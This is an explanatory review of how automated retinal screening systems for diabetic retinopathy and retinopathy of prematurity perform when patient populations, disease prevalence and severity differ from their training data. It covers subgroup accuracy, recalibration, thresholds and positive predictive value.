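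Two photographs of the same eye gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The genetic evidence that the score measures pigment is strong. In 37,067 people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large British health study, Rajesh and colleagues found 20 places in the genome associated with the score. Earlier research had linked 17 of them to hair, skin or eye colour.

Scores differed between ethnic groups on average but overlapped heavily. When the researchers divided the UK Biobank scores into fifths, every ethnic group had images in every fifth, except that the palest had none from Chinese participants. One therefore cannot infer a person's ethnicity from the score, or the score from a label such as "Asian", which covers a wide range of retinal colours. Rajesh and colleagues argue that ethnicity is a social category that researchers have used as a rough substitute for biology, and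 that a direct measurement would describe a dataset more precisely. They recommend reporting the range of scores in training and test data, and accuracy at different levels of pigment.

The pigment score would help with covariate shift calculations because it is a function of the image x, unlike ethnicity, which the image may not reveal. A clinic could compare its scores with the developer's without any patient records. If it found a higher proportion of dark retinas than in the source data, it could give more weight to the dark images in the developer's test set.

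The score has several limitations for this use. Cameras render colour differently, and Rajesh and colleagues have not yet standardized the score across them, so a change of camera could be mistaken for a change in population. Their quality filter kept only 74,851 of 135,592 UK Biobank photographs. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that participants with ungradable images were older and more often of non-White background, so the filter may be more likely to exclude the people the score is meant to represent. Rajesh and colleagues have also not yet assessed the score in diseased retinas. They cite a macular degeneration model that gave more false positives in people with a particular pigment gene variant, but they did not test whether the score predicts the errors of a diabetic screening system.

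Even a perfect measure of pigment would not capture other differences between ethnic groups, such as age, years with diabetes and access to treatment. A programme that reported pigment instead of ethnicity could miss a gap in care, so it makes more sense to record both.

### Eight commercial systems in North East London

The best evidence on subgroups comes from a comparison of eight products in North East London, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025). The team invited 25 manufacturers to take part, and eight agreed. The team ran the eight products on every screening visit from 2021 and 2022, which came to 202,886 visits by 126,365 people. About 32% of the visits were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients. No manufacturer had trained its software on these images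 or could see the human grades.

The study was large because the most serious disease, proliferative retinopathy, is rare. Only 1,978 visits, about 1%, received that grade. Rudnicka and colleagues chose a target of 200,000 visits so that they could estimate detection of this disease with similar precision in each of the three main ethnic groups.

The overall range of sensitivity for referable disease, 83.7% to 98.7%, hides a large difference by severity:

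| Final human grade | Visits | Sensitivity across the eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mild retinopathy with disease at the macula | 18,620 | 79.5% to 98.3% |
| Pre-proliferative retinopathy | 3,881 | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Proliferative retinopathy | 1,978 | 95.8% to 99.5% |

Mild retinopathy with disease at the macula made up 76% of all referable cases, so it largely determined each system's overall sensitivity. Sensitivity for these cases also varied most between patient subgroups. Within a single system, the differences were usually less than 5 percentage points, but they reached 16 points between age groups. For the two more severe grades, the differences were typically under 2 points, though they reached 7 in the older age groups. A system can miss several of the many lesions in severe disease and still flag the patient, whereas detecting a mild case may depend on a few small exudates.

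Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable across ethnic groups. The data support this for severe disease, but two products were noticeably less sensitive to referable disease as a whole in Black patients than in White patients. Sensitivity was 83.9% against 91.0% for DRISTi, and 80.3% against 87.6% for Retmarker. Of 18,887 patients who had referable disease but good eyesight, each system missed only between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. Most of the other patients it missed would have had a check-up within six months under the existing service.

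The false positive rates varied much more. The table gives the share of visits without referable disease that each system flagged:

| System | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 30–44 | 45–59 | 60–74 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (DRISTi) | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 49.4% | 66.4% |
| B (EyeArt) | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 32.9% | 40.6% | 56.2% |
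| C (Eyecheckup) | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 61.4% | 68.1% |
| D (MONA) | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| E (NEC) | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 69.4% | 77.5% |
| F (OphtAI) | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| G (Remidio) | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 20.4% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 28.3% |
| H (Retmarker) | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 35.4% | 17.3% | 17.9% | 25.2% | 40.4% |

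These rates look high partly because the manufacturers designed the systems to flag any retinopathy, including mild cases that do not need a referral. A group with more mild cases will therefore have a higher "false positive" rate even if the software reads every image correctly. The rates varied about as widely between products among visits with no visible retinopathy.

Seven of the eight products had their lowest false-positive rate somewhere between ages 30 and 59, and higher rates in younger and older patients. This pattern would be expected if sheen causes errors in young eyes and cataract causes them in old ones. The exception, Eyecheckup, had its lowest rate in patients under 30.

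Differences by ethnicity were not as consistent. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged White patients most often, while EyeArt, MONA and Remidio flagged Black patients most often. All eight systems analyzed the same photographs, so these opposite patterns must come partly from the systems. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged White patients more often whether or not the patients had referable disease, as if the threshold were lower for White patients, although each system used a single threshold for everyone. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that differences such as those between age groups may require tailored systems.

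Human graders also find older patients' eyes harder to read. Over eight years in two London programmes, first graders marked 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in patients under 30, but only 91.7% in those aged 75 and over. The reference standard comes from the same cloudy photographs. If nobody can see the disease in them, a system's miss counts as a true negative, so sensitivity may decline more steeply with age than measured.

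The headline sensitivities exclude about 5,600 visits whose final human grade was "ungradable". The published rates imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits and MONA only about 36%, so MONA classed some 3,600 of them as healthy. MONA may have been able to assess images that the human graders could not, but there is no grade to check its results against. Counting ungradable visits as cases the software should flag lowers MONA's sensitivity in patients aged 75 and over from 76.2% to 59.1%.

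Some of the missing information is available outside the photograph. The London graders had measurements of each patient's eyesight, but the software did not. Rudnicka and colleagues tried flagging everyone whose eyesight was 6/12 or worse, regardless of the software's result. The range of sensitivities for referable disease rose from 83.7–98.7% to 87–99%, and the number of patients flagged increased only slightly.

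### When the mix of patients changes

A simplified programme shows what these differences do when the population changes. Suppose it uses Retmarker, and all its patients are either White or South Asian. At first, 30% of the patients without referable disease are White. The overall false positive rate is

0.3 × 32.5% + 0.7 × 19.4% = 23.3%.

If the White share then rises to 80%, the rate becomes

0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 19.4% = 29.9%.

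For every 10,000 patients without referable disease, human graders receive about 655 more sets of photographs, although the software treats each patient as before. This is subgroup shift, because the source already contained both groups. The same change would lower EyeArt's rate from 38.5% to 36.6% and make almost no difference to OphtAI's.

The White patients' higher rate with Retmarker may well be partly due to age rather than ethnicity. If they are older on average, a programme that gained young White patients would see a smaller increase than the calculation predicts. The published table does not break down the rates by age and ethnicity together, but a rough calculation suggests that age is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If age alone determined Retmarker's rate, nearly half of the White patients would have to be 75 or over, and the rest between 60 and 74, to reach 32.5%. White patients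 would then have to account for about nine in ten of the programme's visits by people aged 75 and over.

Results for one population may not carry over to another, even with related software. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, tested DAIRET, the Italian version of Retmarker, on 1,051 patients at a hospital in Lombardy. It flagged all 25 patients with referable disease. A bright reflection near the macula was the most likely cause of one false positive. Specificity was lower in patients under 65 than in older ones, whereas in London the oldest group had the highest false positive rate. These results do not strictly conflict, because the under-65 group combines young patients, for whom Retmarker did badly in London, with middle-aged ones, for whom it did well. The Italian clinic also used no pupil-widening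 drops and excluded anyone previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Even so, a manager could easily have been wrong in using the London results to predict which Lombard patients would get false positives.

### A research model with larger gaps

Koch and colleagues found much larger differences in sensitivity. They trained a neural network on photographs from Californian clinics, mainly to study methods for detecting distribution shift, and tested it on 26,150 images. Overall sensitivity for referable disease was 0.66 and specificity was 0.98.

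| Self-reported ethnicity | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 18,251 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| White | 2,977 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| African descent | 1,979 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 1,273 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Indian | 1,212 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Native American | 261 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Multi-racial | 197 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

The lowest figure is based on very few cases. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 45 of the 261 Native American images showed referable disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The uncertainty is larger still because the dataset has about four images per patient, and a model that misreads one image of a patient is more likely to misread the others.

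However, the gap in sensitivity between White patients (0.54) and Indian patients (0.79) is too large to put down to chance, since by the same calculation there were roughly 265 referable images from White patients and 430 from Indian patients. White patients had nearly the worst sensitivity despite being the second-largest group in training, so dark retinas or small groups in the training data alone do not explain the pattern. Referable disease was about four times as common in the Indian patients' images, so their cases may also have been more severe.

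The most likely reason for the contrast with London is a difference in thresholds. Suppose the scores of diseased eyes follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and the second group's curve sits half a standard deviation lower. A threshold that catches 98% of diseased eyes in the first group catches 94% in the second, a gap of 4 points. With the same scores, a stricter threshold that catches 66% in the first group catches 46% in the second, a gap of 20 points. Koch and colleagues' model used a strict threshold, with few false alarms and many misses, while most of the commercial systems used lenient ones.

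A lenient threshold can shift the difference in error rates between groups from patients with disease to healthy patients. In California, sensitivity varied by 29 percentage points between ethnic groups and specificity by 3. In London, sensitivity for severe disease barely varied, but one system's false positive rate was 17 percentage points higher for White patients than for Black patients. The London pattern is much better for patients, because in a programme with human graders a false alarm mostly takes up graders' time. But a study that reports only sensitivity could make a lenient system look fair even if it sends one group for unnecessary checks far more often than another.

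Other differences between the studies favour the commercial products. Koch and colleagues say that their model is not suitable for clinical use without recalibration. It assessed single images, whereas the London systems gave one result for a whole visit, typically with six photographs, so they had several chances to detect the disease. Manufacturers also chose whether to join the London study. Rudnicka and colleagues point out that those who agreed may have developed their software on similar populations, and that others may have declined for fear of poor results. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the other 17 products would do as well as the eight whose makers agreed to public testing.

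### Young adults with diabetes in India

Developers mostly train and test retinopathy software on people in their fifties or older. Tan-Torres and colleagues, most of whom have worked for Google or an affiliate, asked whether such software would mistake the sheen of young retinas for disease. The software was trained on more than a million images from patients whose average age was above 50. The researchers tested it at a clinic in New Delhi on 321 people aged 18 to 45, nearly all with type 1 diabetes.

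| | Age 18–25 | Age 26–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, moderate or worse retinopathy | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Specificity, moderate or worse retinopathy | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Sensitivity, macular oedema | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity, macular oedema | 97.0% | 92.0% |

Specificity was higher in the younger group for both conditions, although the researchers had expected more errors there. The small differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. For retinopathy itself, the shift to younger patients did not noticeably worsen performance.

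Sensitivity for macular oedema was lower than in earlier studies at both ages, possibly because of errors in the reference standard. Without OCT scans, the graders diagnosed oedema when they saw hard exudates near the macula in a photograph. Ophthalmologists who later reviewed the images found that sheen could be mistaken for exudates. If the graders recorded sheen as oedema and the software correctly did not, the study counted a miss. All 13 missed oedema cases and all 7 missed retinopathy cases had sheen, but so did 94% of all the images, so this does not show that sheen caused the misses. Even if sheen made no difference, there would be about a 29% chance that all 20 missed cases had it.

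Tan-Torres and colleagues add that the same mislabelling could also have made the software look more accurate than it was. When both the graders and the software mistake sheen for exudates, a false positive is counted as a true positive, which raises both sensitivity and specificity. Only OCT can show how often the mislabelling had each effect.

The study was also an easier test than most clinics would be. Staff gave everyone pupil-widening drops, the researchers excluded 22 people with a history of cataract, and over 99% of the images were gradable. The "older" group ended at 45, so the study did not compare young patients with the people over 50 on whom the software was trained. The London results show that other products can perform worse on young patients, since Retmarker and NEC both had much higher false positive rates in patients under 30 than in those aged 30 to 44.

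### Premature infants and neonatal care

Which infants are at risk of retinopathy of prematurity depends on how well a country's hospitals care for newborns. Where intensive care is scarce, very premature infants usually die before the disease can develop. As care improves, more of them survive, but in units that lack the staff or equipment to control oxygen closely, larger and more mature infants also develop severe disease. In the best-equipped units, careful use of oxygen protects the larger infants, so severe disease occurs almost entirely in the smallest.

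*Characteristics of Infants With Severe Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Gilbert, Fielder and colleagues, 2005) reports the birth weights and gestational ages of 1,353 infants with severe disease in 13 countries, mostly from 1996 to 2002. In Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, the mean birth weight was between 737 and 763 grams, and the mean gestational age was about 25 weeks. At the centres in the ten less developed countries, the means ranged from 903 to 1,527 grams and from 26 to 33 weeks. The data came from a mixture of hospitals and referral centres, some of which may not be typical of their countries, but the difference is large and consistent. Neonatal care has probably changed in many of these places since then, so the averages are likely out of date.

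Care also changes over time within a country. In the 1940s and 1950s, British infants who went blind from the disease had a mean birth weight of 1,370 grams, close to the figures from India around 2000. By the late 1990s, the British mean for severe disease was 737 grams. A system trained on infants from one decade could therefore be used on a different population in another, even in the same hospital.

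Screening rules determine which of these infants appear in a dataset. The United States screens infants who weigh 1,500 grams or less at birth or were born at 30 weeks or earlier, along with some heavier infants who have been unstable, according to FutureLearn's *Which babies should be screened for ROP?* Sweden uses only the length of pregnancy, with a limit of 32 weeks. In Gilbert and colleagues' data, 142 of the 1,091 infants with severe disease in less developed countries (13%) were too large and mature to meet the British screening criteria of the time, compared with 1 of 262 in the three richest countries. A developer who trains on images from a rich country's programme will have few pictures of larger infants with severe disease, and importance weighting cannot make up for cases that the source lacks.

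Whether this harms accuracy depends on how different those infants' retinas look. Coyner, Murickan and colleagues (2024) provide some reassurance in *Multinational External Validation of Autonomous Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening*. They trained the i-ROP system on 843 infants and tested it on telemedicine programmes in the United States and India. Type 1 disease needs treatment. More-than-mild disease also includes moderate cases and eyes with early vessel changes, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's summary of the study (AAO, 2024).

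| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 1,545 | 2,699 |
| Examinations | 6,245 | 5,635 |
| Infants with type 1 disease | 18 (1.2%) | 68 (2.5%) |
| AUC, more-than-mild disease | 0.896 | 0.920 |
| AUC, type 1 disease | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Sensitivity per examination, more-than-mild disease | 83.5% | 80.8% |
| Infants with type 1 disease flagged before diagnosis | 100% | 100% |

The system ranked infants about equally well in both countries. It missed roughly one in six examinations with more-than-mild disease in the United States and one in five in India, but it flagged every infant who went on to develop type 1 disease. Repeated examinations help explain this, since early changes missed one week may be detected the next. The American infants had four examinations on average and the Indian infants two. The American result for type 1 disease is based on only 18 infants, so the true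 detection rate there could be as low as 81%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of differences between the infants. The Indian programme also used a second type of camera, and a difficulty with larger infants could cancel out an advantage from something else. According to AAO (2024), neither dataset includes images from infants with a detached retina, so the system was not tested on the most advanced disease. Coyner and colleagues suggest that a person should review every infant's first examination. That precaution matters most where screening rules leave out larger infants. In Ecuador, several infants above the original limit of 1,500 grams were not examined until their retinas had detached beyond repair, and the programme then raised its limit to 1,900 grams.

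## Differences in disease prevalence and severity

Type 1 retinopathy of prematurity was about twice as common among the Indian infants in the i-ROP study as among the American ones. Such a difference in prevalence changes the probability that an infant flagged by the software has the disease, even if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both countries. A difference in severity can also change sensitivity and specificity themselves.

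### How PPV depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and F the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Of all the patients screened, a share Se × π have the disease and receive a flag, and a share F × (1 − π) are healthy and receive one anyway. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule applied to a screening test:

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + F × (1 − π)]

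In AEYE-1, the first of the AEYE-DS trials, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 92.98% and a specificity of 91.36%, so F is 8.64%. Their percentages correspond to 53 of 57 patients with the disease and 35 false alarms among 405 patients without it. At the trial's prevalence of 12.3%, the formula gives

0.9298 × 0.123 / (0.9298 × 0.123 + 0.0864 × 0.877) = 0.114 / 0.190 = 60%.

With the same software and the same accuracy within each diagnosis, clinics with less disease would see this:

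| Prevalence | Flagged per 1,000 patients | Flagged and diseased | PPV | Missed cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 190 | 114 | 60% | 9 |
| 4% | 120 | 37 | 31% | 3 |
| 2% | 103 | 19 | 18% | 1 |

False alarms rise only from 76 to 85 per 1,000, because most patients are healthy in all three clinics, while true positives fall by a factor of six. A negative result becomes slightly more reliable because there are fewer cases to miss.

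The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A positive result multiplies these odds by Se/F, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 10.8 for AEYE-1 at any prevalence. Keeping a PPV of 60% at a prevalence of 4% would require a ratio of about 36, or a specificity of 97.4% if sensitivity is unchanged.

Small differences in specificity can therefore change the PPV substantially. The two later AEYE trials had PPVs of 68% and 53%, although their published figures imply a prevalence of about 12% in both. The gap comes almost entirely from the difference in specificity, which was 94% in the first trial and 89% in the second. AEYE-1's specificity could plausibly lie anywhere from 88.2% to 93.7%, which at 4% prevalence puts the PPV between 25% and 38%.

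Overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the software classifies correctly, hides the problem. At a prevalence of 2%, a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, while AEYE-DS would be 91% accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. It describes how to recalculate a test result for a new prevalence by weighting each diseased patient in the test set by the ratio of new to old prevalence, and each healthy patient by the ratio of the new to old proportion of healthy patients. Applying AEYE-1 to a clinic with 4% prevalence would require weights of 0.04/0.123 = 0.33 for diseased patients and 0.96/0.877 = 1.09 for healthy patients.

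### Correcting the scores

Prevalence shift also makes the software's stated probabilities wrong. For any image x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as a product of two factors:

odds of disease given x = [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor is how much more typical the image is of diseased eyes than of healthy ones. Under prevalence shift it stays the same, and only the second factor changes. If a score s is calibrated at the source prevalence π₀, the correct odds at the target prevalence π₁ are therefore

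s/(1 − s) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

A fall in prevalence from 12.3% to 4% multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 0.0417/0.1403, or about 0.30. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which fall to 0.30, or a probability of 0.23. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.73, and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.03.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same remedy as adjusting probabilities by the ratio of new to old prevalence. The adjustment has to be applied to the probabilities of both disease and health. For the score of 0.50, the disease value becomes 0.50 × 0.04/0.123 = 0.163 and the health value becomes 0.50 × 0.96/0.877 = 0.547. Dividing 0.163 by the total gives 0.23 again, whereas adjusting only the disease probability would give 0.16.

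In a network whose last layer computes z, the correction subtracts 1.21 from z for every patient. This doesn't change the patients' ranking, so the AUC stays the same. A good AUC therefore doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Flores and colleagues point out that AUC measures how well a model would do if its scores were ideally calibrated, whether or not they are.

The source prevalence in the formula is the one at which the scores were calibrated, which may be far from that of any real clinic. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on a more balanced mix of sick and healthy patients than is found in practice. If half the training images showed disease and nobody recalibrated the model, a score of 0.50 would mean a 4% chance of disease in a clinic with 4% prevalence, and a score of 0.96 would mean a 50% chance. The information needed for the correction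 is not always public. Vassallo and colleagues report that the maker of DAIRET treats details of its training data as proprietary.

A single prevalence correction for a whole clinic can also be wrong for every patient. Suppose prevalence was 12.3% in two equally large age groups and is now 2% in the younger and 6% in the older. The clinic's average is now 4%, so the correction lowers a predicted probability of 0.50 to 0.23 in both groups, when it should be 0.13 in the younger group and 0.31 in the older. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports this effect in experiments on non-medical data, where a shift in prevalence at deployment increased the difference in bias between groups for every training method tested.

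### What to do with the operating threshold

The threshold for flagging a patient depends on how bad a programme considers a missed case compared with a false alarm. If it considers a missed case nine times as bad, flagging a patient whose probability of disease is p is the better choice when 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.10.

When prevalence falls from 12.3% to 4%, the programme can follow this rule either by correcting the scores and keeping the threshold at 0.10, or by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.27. The two methods are equivalent, so doing both would correct twice for the same change.

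Either way, the software no longer flags patients with old scores between 0.10 and 0.27, some of whom have the disease, so sensitivity falls. These misses are acceptable under a rule that minimises total harm, because healthy patients now outnumber diseased ones in that range by more than nine to one. A programme that has promised to find a fixed share of cases may not accept them. Under pure prevalence shift, it can keep its sensitivity by leaving the old scores and threshold unchanged, but its PPV will be lower. The right choice depends on whether the programme is trying to limit total harm or to guarantee a detection rate.

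Many clinics don't have the choice. DAIRET reports only "suspected" or "not suspected", and the user cannot see a score or alter the threshold.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau et al., 2023) provides the best general evidence on these corrections. The study used 30 medical image classification tasks, including one with fundus photographs, and varied the gap between prevalence at development and at deployment. Ignoring this gap could leave the scores badly calibrated and the decision threshold far from its best value, and could make the usual performance metrics a poor guide to how the model would do on the new population.

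The proposed workflow starts with an estimate of prevalence at the new site. The user recalibrates the scores with it, chooses the decision rule that minimizes the expected loss from errors, and calculates performance metrics for the new prevalence. No step requires labelled images from the new site. Across the 30 tasks, the workflow improved the classifiers' decisions and made estimates of their performance more reliable. The tasks are very different, so it is hard to predict the benefit for any particular screening product from this result. The experiments also changed only the class proportions and kept the kinds of image within each class the same, as the correction assumes, so they show its benefit only when that assumption holds.

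Few developers seem to take these steps. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early esophageal cancer, states that common development workflows don't handle prevalence shift sufficiently.

### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

The workflow needs the new prevalence, which a clinic may not know. But it can count flags, and the share of patients flagged, r, depends on prevalence:

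r = Se × π + F × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (r − F) / (Se − F).

If AEYE-DS flags 12% of a clinic's patients, the corrected prevalence estimate is (0.12 − 0.0864) / (0.9298 − 0.0864) = 0.04, or 4%. Using the flag rate itself as the prevalence would overestimate it threefold.

The method comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies it to language models that score other models' answers, credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Lipton and colleagues found a forerunner from 1966. Their version handles any number of diagnoses. For a model with five grades, it solves five equations for the five prevalences, using the frequency of each output grade at the new site and a table of how often each true grade receives each output grade. The model can be biased and badly calibrated, as long as its outputs distinguish the diagnoses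 at all. In the two-class formula, Se and F must differ, because if the model flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, the share it flagged would not depend on how many were sick.

Because of chance variation, 120 flags among 1,000 patients could plausibly reflect a prevalence anywhere from 1.6% to 6.4%. Screening 10,000 patients would narrow the range to between 3.2% and 4.7%, but only if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. A 12% flag rate implies a prevalence of 0.3% if AEYE-1's true specificity is at the bottom of its plausible range, and 6.6% if it is at the top. Screening more patients at the new clinic cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the 405 healthy patients in the original trial. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point would take about 3,000 healthy patients.

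The problem gets worse as disease gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme example from online content moderation. When one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The formula can also produce a negative prevalence. If AEYE-DS flagged 8% of patients, fewer than expected from false positives alone, the estimate would be −0.8%.

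Everything so far assumes pure prevalence shift, with p(x|y) unchanged. Suppose prevalence stays at 4%, but the clinic buys a camera that raises the false positive rate from 8.6% to 12.6%. The flag rate goes from 12.0% to 15.9%. The formula still uses the old false positive rate, so it reports a prevalence of

(0.159 − 0.0864) / 0.8434 = 8.6%.

The clinic appears to have twice as much disease as before. If it trusted this estimate, it would also assign every patient a higher probability of disease, just when flags have become less reliable. It would expect half of its flagged patients to have the disease, when the true figure is 23%. The clinic would discover the mistake once specialists had examined 100 flagged patients and confirmed disease in only about 23.

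### When severity changes

Like a new camera, a change in the mix of disease severities can break the assumption that p(x|y) stays constant. The label "diseased" covers everything from a few small haemorrhages to a retina full of new vessels, so the distribution of images with that label depends on how many patients have each severity. If the mix changes, p(x|y) changes even though each stage looks the same as before. Sensitivity is then an average over a different group of patients. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect.

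Vassallo and colleagues' results from Lombardy show how it works. DAIRET flagged the following shares of patients at each grade:

| Ophthalmologist's grade | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 866 | 161 (18.6%) |
| Mild | 160 | 85 (53.1%) |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 (100%) |

Sensitivity for retinopathy of any grade was 59.5% (110 of 185). Most of the 185 had mild disease. The software flagged 53.1% of mild cases and 100% of moderate cases. In a clinic where half of the patients with retinopathy had mild disease and half had moderate disease, the same flag rates would give a sensitivity of 0.5 × 53.1% + 0.5 × 100% = 77%.

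When the target is referable disease, mild cases raise the false positive rate, as they did in London. DAIRET's specificity for referable disease was 76.0%, and 16% of the non-referable patients had mild retinopathy. If that share rose to 30%, specificity would drop to 71%.

The prevalence formula also gives the wrong prevalence when severity changes. Suppose 17.6% of patients still have retinopathy, as in Lombardy, but half of these cases are now moderate. DAIRET would flag 28.8% of patients instead of 25.8%. With the old sensitivity, the formula would give a prevalence of 25%, although it is still 17.6% and the disease has only become more severe. Treating "none", "mild" and "moderate" as separate diagnoses would help, because the appearance of each grade is more likely to stay stable than the appearance of "retinopathy" as a whole. But Lipton and colleagues' method would then need outputs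 that distinguish the three grades, and DAIRET has only two outputs.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a simulation to explain why borderline patients matter so much. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a cutoff. The test measures the trait with some error, so it misclassifies mostly people near the cutoff. Shifting the whole population's values up or down changed the prevalence and the number of people just above and just below the cutoff. When prevalence was lower, sensitivity was lower and specificity was higher, and each measure varied by about 30% over the range tested.

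A second simulation used a population with two distinct clusters, one healthy and one sick, and few people in between. Prevalence was 20% in both simulations, but sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99% in the second, compared with 85% and 95% in the first. A clinic therefore cannot predict a test's accuracy from prevalence alone.

Studies of real tests show the same tendency, though less consistently. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant association between prevalence and accuracy in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found both lower specificity and higher sensitivity at higher prevalence in a large sample of diagnostic studies. Leeflang and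 colleagues attribute these differences to mechanisms, such as the mix of patients, that affect both prevalence and accuracy, so prevalence itself is probably not the cause.

Other retinopathy products also detect advanced disease more reliably than milder disease. In the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% overall and 97.6% for patients who needed immediate evaluation. When Hunfeld and colleagues tested it in a German hospital, its sensitivity was highest for severe retinopathy, at 94.4% among patients with usable images. AEYE-DS missed only patients below level 43 on the ETDRS scale. Missing mild cases is safer for patients than missing severe ones, but this pattern means that a single sensitivity figure depends as much on how severe the patients' disease is as on the software.

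Changing the definition of disease has a similar effect to changing the patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study that graded the same patients by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% under the European criteria (EURODIAB) and 68% under the international ones (ICDR), while specificity barely changed (84% and 86%). The published predictive values imply that more patients counted as referable under the international criteria, and the additional ones were probably milder cases that the software missed. Sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was lower still, at 62% to 64%, although a spectrum effect would normally make severe disease easier to detect. The software was probably applying a much stricter cutoff for that category, since specificity there was above 95%.

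### From curated datasets to primary care

Hospital patients with retinopathy tend to have advanced disease, and researchers often compare them with plainly healthy people. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* uses simulated data to show that a sample of very sick and very healthy people can raise accuracy to nearly 100%. Primary care has more of the borderline cases that such a sample leaves out.

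Adjusting for prevalence does not remove this advantage. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. In a hospital study that compared known cases with orthopaedic patients, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection would put these figures into Bayes' rule and expect a PPV of 78%. In a general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%, which gives a PPV of 50%. Both calculations use the 10% prevalence, so the whole 28-point gap comes from the choice of patients.

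Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reported what they believed was the first test of such a system in an ordinary clinic. From December 2016 to May 2017, two nurses at a practice in Midland, Western Australia, photographed 193 patients with diabetes. An ophthalmologist graded every image as the reference standard. Only two patients had disease serious enough to refer. The software flagged both, along with 15 others, so its positive predictive value was 12%.

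Lower disease prevalence accounts for nearly all of the drop in positive predictive value (PPV). Specificity barely changed, at 92% in the clinic and 93% in the team's earlier test on a database of retinal images. But about one image in three showed disease in the databases behind earlier evaluations, compared with 1% of patients in Midland. With a specificity of 92% and an assumed sensitivity of 90%, Bayes' rule predicts a PPV of 85% at the first prevalence and about 11% at the second.

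Sensitivity remained almost unknown, since detecting two of two cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 16%. The published range for the positive predictive value, 8% to 18%, is too narrow for 17 flagged patients, and a standard calculation gives roughly 1% to 36%.

A spectrum effect may still have been present. If specificity usually rises as disease becomes rarer, it should have been higher in Midland than in the databases. Leeflang and colleagues' estimates, as cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, would imply a gain of at least 3 percentage points. There was no gain, perhaps because curated databases contain fewer photographs like those that caused false positives in Midland. Six of the 15 patients with false positives had drusen, and other errors came from a dirty lens, uneven lighting and the sheen of healthy retinas. The team had also trained its network only on images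 of adequate quality.

Studies since then have covered more patients and several other products, but low PPVs remain common:

| Study | Target | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagasingam and colleagues | Referable retinopathy | 1.0% | 2 of 2 cases | 92% | 12% |
| Vassallo and colleagues | Moderate or worse | 2.4% | 25 of 25 cases | 76.0% | 9.2% |
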